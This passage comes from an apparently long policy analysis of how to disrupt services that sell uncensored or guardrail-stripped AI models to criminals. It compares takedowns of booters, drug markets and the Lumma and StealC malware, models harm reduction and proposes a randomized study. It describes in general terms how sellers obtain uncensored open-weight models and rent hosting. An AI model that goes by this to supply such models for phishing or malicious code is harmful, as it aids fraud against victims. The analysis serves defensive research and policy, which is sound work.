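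A lag behind the best models matters more for some tasks than others. A model well behind the best can still translate messages to victims or write a convincing phishing email, as WormGPT apparently could in 2023. Even a short lag could matter a great deal for finding and exploiting new software flaws, because defenders with the better model can find and repair them first. Cutting off sellers can therefore delay their access to the newest abilities, but it does almost nothing about the abilities in most of their adverts.

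Supporters of cutting off sellers reply that even a free model costs money to run. In the earlier comparison of wrapping and hosting, a server cost $800 a month. If that pays for one graphics processor running a small model, 16 subscribers paying $50 a month would cover it. Leading open-weight models are much larger, and one that needed eight such processors would cost $6,400 a month. Covering that would take 128 subscribers, more than many of these services seem to have. A small seller can therefore afford only a small model, which will usually be less capable.

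The seller can avoid the server by paying a company that runs open-weight models for its customers and charges by use, as Kriminal's operators did through OpenRouter. That company can close his account, but many others offer the same models, so a seller banned by one can get an identical model from another, which he could not do with Grok or Claude.

Speed and skill are smaller obstacles for sellers than for buyers. Most of the forum members who found offline models slow and poor were running them for themselves, and most of their complaints predate the newest models. Sellers can afford better equipment, and they rarely need to remove guardrails themselves because hobbyists publish models without them. The NCSC named cheap open models as one of the two sources of AI behind the recent rise in attacks, so at least some attackers have overcome these obstacles.

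Open-weight models might also improve more slowly if AI companies stopped rivals from copying their models through resellers. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, this copying, called distillation, lets a developer build a model faster and at much lower cost. If the makers of open-weight models rely on it heavily, action against resellers would remove criminals' current accounts and also leave them with weaker free models to switch to later.

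### Moderation by model-hosting sites

Hosting sites can't recall uncensored models once people download them, but they can make the models harder to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin et al.) recommends that Hugging Face look for uncensored models itself instead of waiting for users to report them. It also recommends that companies renting out computing power for training check what data their customers use.

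The researchers told Hugging Face and five other sites what they had found. OpenCSG and WiseModel thanked them and promised improvements. OpenCSG's promise could matter because it hosted 2,473 of the models, but WiseModel hosted only one. The researchers don't mention a commitment from ModelScope, which hosted 1,670. Unless the large sites act together, people can get a deleted model from another site.

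Deleting everything on the researchers' list would mostly hurt lawful users. The list has 25 models with more than a million downloads each, including Mistral's general-purpose model. Lin and colleagues also found 229 free programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models. Most were ordinary tools, such as document readers and voice assistants, that people run on their own computers. The researchers classed only 14 as malicious, 11 for role-play and three for storytelling. Their main example imitates Hitler's way of speaking. Removing the underlying models would have broken about 15 harmless programs for each one they classed as malicious, and would not have stopped any hacking tools in the sample.

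A narrower rule would target the 413 models whose descriptions mention offensive cybersecurity, less than 4 per cent of the list. Some of these are for professionals who test their clients' defences, and the company WhiteRabbitNeo openly sells a service based on its own model. Makers could also keep a model on the site by deleting a few words from its description. The rule would still make such models harder for beginners to find, much as Google made booters harder to find by removing them from its search results, but it would have little effect on experienced sellers, who need to find a model only once.

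Model makers could use their licences to act against sellers without deleting anything. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored open-weight models, and ten of the sites offered help with hacking or malicious code. Twenty-five of the 52 used a model whose licence did not permit that kind of commercial use. The makers could complain to the companies that host those websites or process their payments, as software companies did about pirated copies of their products. Criminal sellers would be harder to catch this way because they often hide which model they use, and a maker who released a model for free may not care who sells it.

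## Do buyers stop or move on, and do the comparisons hold?

When an AI company closes a seller's account or police seize the seller's site, customers can give up, pay another seller or run a free model themselves. People who favour different interventions disagree mostly about how many customers make each choice and how well the replacements work.

### How much harm a closure prevents

Suppose that a closure affects a share $a$ of buyers. Of those, a share $s$ stop and the rest, $m = 1 - s$, move to a substitute. Let $u$ be how useful the substitute is for crime, where 1 means as useful as the service they lost. If every buyer does the same amount of harm, total harm falls by

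$$F = a\,[\,s + m(1-u)\,]$$

The numbers in the table are invented. In the first row the fall is 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 36 per cent.

| Situation | Buyers affected | Of those, stop | Usefulness of the substitute | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The substitute is half as useful | 60% | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| A free substitute is just as good | 60% | 20% | 100% | 12% |
| Every service closes, but the free substitute is just as good | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
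| The substitute is a quarter better | 60% | 20% | 125% | 0% |

If a free substitute is just as good, closing every service prevents less harm than closing 60 per cent of the market when the alternatives are poor. The outcome in the last row could happen if a closure pushed buyers of an old chatbot towards a newer tool that carries out attacks itself.

Each intervention mainly changes one term. Seizures and payment controls raise $a$, and warnings raise $s$. Cutting off models lowers $u$, but only if the models that remain are worse. If free models are now about as good as commercial ones for crime, the only gain comes from buyers who stop.

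The sum overstates the benefit of every intervention if the people who stop were doing little harm. In the invented market of 200 fraudsters and 800 dabblers, only dabblers stopped, so $s$ was zero among the fraudsters.

It also describes a single moment, while buyers can keep looking for months. After the booter seizures of December 2022, the number of attacks that booters reported fell by 13 per cent. The seized sites had accounted for less than half of all reported attacks, because the two largest booters survived, so more than a quarter of the seized sites' attacks did not reappear elsewhere at first. Within about six weeks, however, the market had recovered.

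Vu and colleagues recorded some of the searching in their log of visits to the seized booters. A quarter of the 653,107 internet addresses in the log were used to visit more than one seized site, so at least that share of visitors seems to have known of several booters. The other three-quarters may not have given up, because someone who went straight from a seized booter to a working one would appear in the log only once.

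### Dark-web drug markets

Dark web drug markets provide a longer record of buyers moving elsewhere after a closure. Many dealers sell on each of these websites, so closing one is more like closing a crime forum than a single chatbot service. In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries arrested 17 people and closed Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra in Operation Onymous. Two other large markets, Agora and Evolution, stayed open.

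*Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) used copies of the five sites from January 2014 to March 2015 and estimated sales from customer reviews. Reviews fell for nine weeks, even on the two markets that police had not touched. They then recovered, and two months after the operation, sales measured this way appeared to be about twice as high as before it, so the buyers, or new ones like them, had moved to other markets.

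The dealers appeared to behave differently. Of those who had sold only on the closed markets, 6 per cent were selling on Agora or Evolution four weeks later, and 8 per cent after twelve weeks. Some of the others probably returned under new names that the researchers could not trace. Sales still recovered, although most of the old sellers were no longer visible. A count of sellers who quit is therefore poor evidence that a market has shrunk.

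In the same figures, a quarter of the dealers who had sold only on the two surviving markets were not selling there four weeks after the operation. Some may have been frightened off, but many dealer accounts are short-lived anyway. Without a comparison group, a study could mistake this ordinary turnover for an effect of the operation.

Prices did not rise, contrary to the theory behind drug crackdowns. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni point out that dealers could have kept the price the same and sent less of the drug or a weaker version. A chatbot seller could do the same by switching to a cheaper model, so researchers would need to track quality as well as price.

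They also argue that buyers turned to fewer, more trusted dealers, because the average dealer's share of sales stopped falling. This doesn't follow, because the average share on a market with $N$ active dealers is always $1/N$. It depends only on the number of dealers, not on how buyers choose among them. Gaps in the data also ruled out the kind of time-series model that researchers used for booters.

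#### The market that police ran

Police designed Operation Bayonet, in July 2017, to exploit displacement. The FBI closed AlphaBay, then the leading market, and said nothing, so users thought it had failed. Many moved to Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days and switched off the encryption of private messages, which let them read details such as delivery addresses. They then closed it and announced what they had done.

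Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, traced the 220 sellers who joined a third site, Dream Market, that July and August. They searched for each seller's user name and encryption key on other markets. About half had sold on AlphaBay only, 8 per cent on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and 2 per cent on Hansa only. The other 40 per cent had no traceable past. (The paper's text gives AlphaBay's share as 40 per cent, but its count of 131 sellers with a past fits only the higher figure.)

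Van Wegberg and Verburgh conclude that an ordinary takedown makes sellers move to other markets, while a police-run market makes them abandon their identities. About a third of the 131 sellers had changed their user name, their key or both. A drug dealer who changes his name loses the reviews attached to it.

But the contrast between the two closures is weaker than it looks. Hansa was a minor market before AlphaBay closed, so only a few sellers could have come from it alone. The study also has no figure for how many sellers with no known history joined Dream Market in a normal month. And fewer than 130 of the arrivals had sold on AlphaBay, which American officials said had more than 40,000 sellers. Nearly all of AlphaBay's sellers either stopped or went where the study could not track them.

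The tactic would do less damage to chatbot sellers, who have little reputation to lose because anyone can use a famous name. Customers who had typed their plans into a police-run chatbot would have more to fear. But Dutch police had to let drug sales continue for almost a month, and running a working chatbot would raise the same problem.

### Lumma

The password-stealing malware Lumma is a closer match to the chatbot trade. Its makers rented it to criminals, including people with little technical skill, and it had direct competitors. It also suffered two different shocks in one year.

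The first was a takedown in May 2025, when police and companies seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, including five that customers and administrators used to log in. According to Lumma's developer, the authorities also wiped his server twice, including the backups, and replaced the login page with one that collected customers' internet addresses. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the number of Trend Micro customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly and returned to its usual level in June and July. Lumma's operators had moved much of their hosting from Cloudflare to other providers, some of them Russian.

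The second shock allegedly came from competitors, according to Trend Micro's *Shifts in the Underground*. From late August, somebody published the names, passport numbers and bank details of five people said to run Lumma, though Trend Micro could not confirm that they were involved. On 17 September the operators reportedly lost control of their Telegram accounts. Trend Micro reports that Lumma's activity fell sharply that month and that customers discussed moving to two rivals, Vidar and StealC, while other sellers competed for them.

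Exposure thus seems to have hurt Lumma more than the loss of 2,300 domains, which fits the argument for attacking trust. But Trend Micro saw activity rise again from the week of 20 October, about seven weeks after the decline began. Paganini (2026), in *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption*, reports a further surge in February.

The customers who left Lumma did not stop stealing passwords. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes Vidar filling the gaps that Lumma left, and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists Vidar, StealC and Lumma, with its clones, as the leading password stealers in 2026. In the sum, $a$ was large for Lumma's customers, but $u$ was close to 1. Neither Trend Micro report gives a total for all password stealers, which would show whether the public gained anything.

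Police then targeted StealC, one of the services buyers had moved to. They dismantled its servers in June 2026, its operators rebuilt, and police took down more than 100 servers in November without making any arrests (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*). It is too early to tell whether this repeated action worked, though it is the obvious response when buyers move to replacement services.

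Seizing Lumma's servers can interrupt thefts already under way, because stolen data has to travel from the victim's computer to servers that the operators control. Shutting down a chatbot, by contrast, doesn't stop customers from using phishing emails they have already saved.

### Six features that decide whether the comparisons hold

Hughes and colleagues borrow an account of how a criminal use of technology grows. It must overcome barriers to entry and find a way to expand, and then it meets bottlenecks, defenders and eventually saturation. An intervention should do most damage at a bottleneck, and the bottlenecks differ across the three markets. Booters need capacity to send traffic, and ransomware groups need skilled affiliates and victims who trust them. Chatbot sellers need a model that doesn't refuse requests, and such models are no longer scarce.

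| Feature | Booters | Ransomware programmes | Criminal model services | Effect on the interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Two sites made over half of reported attacks | LockBit and ALPHV took very roughly a quarter of payments in 2023 | No dominant seller known; few model suppliers in 2023, many now | Weakens seizures, and weakens access denial as suppliers multiply |
| Cost of re-entry | A site takes hours to rebuild, but most visitors are lost | Servers return quickly, affiliates slowly | A new supplier account and a new channel | Weakens seizures; favours making accounts and channels harder to replace |
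| Repeat use | Every attack needs the service | The affiliate needs the group until the victim pays | Saved text and code keep working | Weakens seizures; monthly fees help payment controls |
| Buyer skill | Low | Mixed; many beginners earn nothing | Probably low among subscribers | Favours warnings, but mostly for the least harmful buyers |
| Trust | Little needed | Essential | Little needed | Weakens exposure, except against account resellers |
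| Free substitutes | Few for unskilled buyers | Leaked software, without the group's name | Plentiful | Weakens everything aimed at sellers |

Seizures work best against a market with a few big sellers whom police can reach. EvilTokens was such a seller, but nobody knows whether one seller dominates the trade in plain chatbots. In 2023 the suppliers were concentrated, which favoured action by one AI company, but they are less so now.

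Chatbot sellers can rebuild at least as fast as booter operators, who needed a few hours. LockBit's site returned a week after Operation Cronos, but the new site did not restore the group's lost income. A chatbot seller could still lose his audience, which makes the chat platform important. Vu and colleagues found that Discord often banned booters' channels quickly and that those channels had far fewer subscribers than the ones on Telegram. If Telegram acted as fast, a seller would have to find his customers again after each ban. Lumma's decline coincided with the loss of its Telegram accounts, but its alleged operators were also exposed, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

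Before the seizures, the average visitor to a booter came about twice a day. Customers have to order each attack, which typically lasts five to ten minutes, so a closed booter stops causing harm immediately. Fraudsters who only want a convincing email need a chatbot once. Those who use it to answer victims every day would notice a closure at once, but they also have the strongest reason to replace it the same day. Payment controls are somewhat more effective against repeat use, because a monthly subscriber has to get past them every month, while the buyer of a one-off program has to do so only once.

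Booter customers rarely hide their IP addresses, so police can find and warn them. Dabblers who buy criminal chatbots may be just as careless, but the forum evidence suggests that they get little from the tools. Skilled forum members mostly use ordinary AI products, which action against WormGPT's successors would not affect. Chatbot buyers would therefore probably respond to warnings much as booter customers do, but the warnings would probably prevent less harm.

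Lumma's customers trusted its operators to protect them, much as ransomware affiliates trust their group. The people who exposed Lumma's alleged team accused it of putting profit ahead of its clients' security. A chatbot subscriber has less at stake. Resellers of stolen AI accounts are more like ransomware affiliates, and they may also depend on password stealers. Flashpoint describes the login details that this malware collects as the raw material of the trade in access, which presumably includes access to AI accounts.

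The comparisons with booters and ransomware groups are both weakest on free substitutes. A booter sells traffic from servers that its customers don't have and that a free program cannot supply. Ransomware groups' software has leaked, but the leaks don't give anyone else a group's name or its record with victims. A chatbot seller offers text, which buyers can produce themselves with a downloaded model. The booter results therefore probably overstate the harm that closures prevent, even where they describe the sellers accurately.

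The exception is a service that customers value for something other than its model. EvilTokens gave its customers working phishing pages and access to mailboxes, and a free model would not replace either. Evidence from booters and Lumma should carry over better to such services than to a chatbot sold under a criminal brand.

### A study that could settle it

The dispute lasts partly because police usually act against many services on the same day, often just before Christmas, and researchers then look for a drop in activity. A better study would need police, researchers and payment companies to agree on a design before the first closure.

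1. For several months, researchers identify working services with test purchases. Each week they record the price, the payment wallets and how well each service does on a fixed, private set of tests.
2. They sort the services into groups that share customers, such as those that advertise on the same forum or in the same language.
3. They draw lots for the order in which police close the groups. The groups still waiting serve as the comparison.
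4. Police leave at least three months between closures, because booter attacks took about six weeks to recover and the drug markets about nine.
5. After each closure, an independent team receives the customer records with names and addresses replaced by codes, so that it can recognise a customer without identifying him.

Grouping matters because customers who lose one service may move to another used as a comparison. The comparison service would then grow, and the closure would look more effective than it was. Fear can also spread, as it seems to have done from the closed drug markets to the open ones.

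The weekly figures for each group could then go into an extended version of the model that researchers used to test the European police adverts:

$$\log y_{gt} = \alpha_g + \lambda_t + \sum_{k} \delta_k D^{k}_{gt} + \varepsilon_{gt}$$

Here $y_{gt}$ is an outcome for group $g$ in week $t$, such as income reaching known wallets or the price of a given quality. As before, $\alpha_g$, $\lambda_t$ and $\varepsilon_{gt}$ stand for lasting group differences, shared weekly events and random variation. The new term $D^{k}_{gt}$ is 1 if police closed services in that group $k$ weeks earlier. Each $\delta_k$ measures the effect $k$ weeks after a closure, so in a rebound the $\delta_k$ would drift back to zero.

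Police could answer the question about buyers more directly from customer records. When they close the second group, they can see how many of the first group's customers have moved there. Suppose 15 per cent have, and the second group holds half of the remaining market. If displaced customers spread across services in proportion to market share, about 30 per cent moved to another paid service. The second group's records would also show how many of its own customers cancelled in the months when it operated undisturbed, which is the ordinary turnover to allow for.

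The other 70 per cent would be harder to interpret, because someone who runs a free model leaves no payment or account records. Researchers could invite a random sample of them to anonymous interviews, but those still committing fraud would have reason to refuse. Police could also look for new victims whose money went to bank accounts or wallets named in the seized chats. That would miss much of the fraud, judging by how few complaints Microsoft could match to EvilTokens.

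The bigger obstacle is the size of the market. Suppose that 30 per cent of customers stop paying anyone within three months if police leave their service alone, and 40 per cent if they close it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a study would need this many customers on each side:

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6}{(0.4-0.3)^2} \approx 353$$

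But customers of the same service tend to behave alike because they face the same prices and rumours. If each service has 100 customers and the correlation between them is 0.05, the study needs about six times as many customers ($1 + 99 \times 0.05$), or 2,100 from 21 services on each side. These inputs are guesses, but Group-IB counted only a little over 1,000 users of the self-hosted models it studied. With five services on each side, the study could detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more.

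Researchers would therefore have to include account resellers, phishing services and password stealers, and report each type separately and together. Closing services in random order need not spare any seller, since police can't close them all at once and always have to choose which to close first. But it would prevent police from starting with the biggest seller.

The booter research provides some of the groundwork, including advance tests of the services and a log of 20.7 million requests to the seized sites. StealC could provide an inexpensive trial. If police captured its customer list in both June and November, comparing the two lists would show how many customers had returned within five months.
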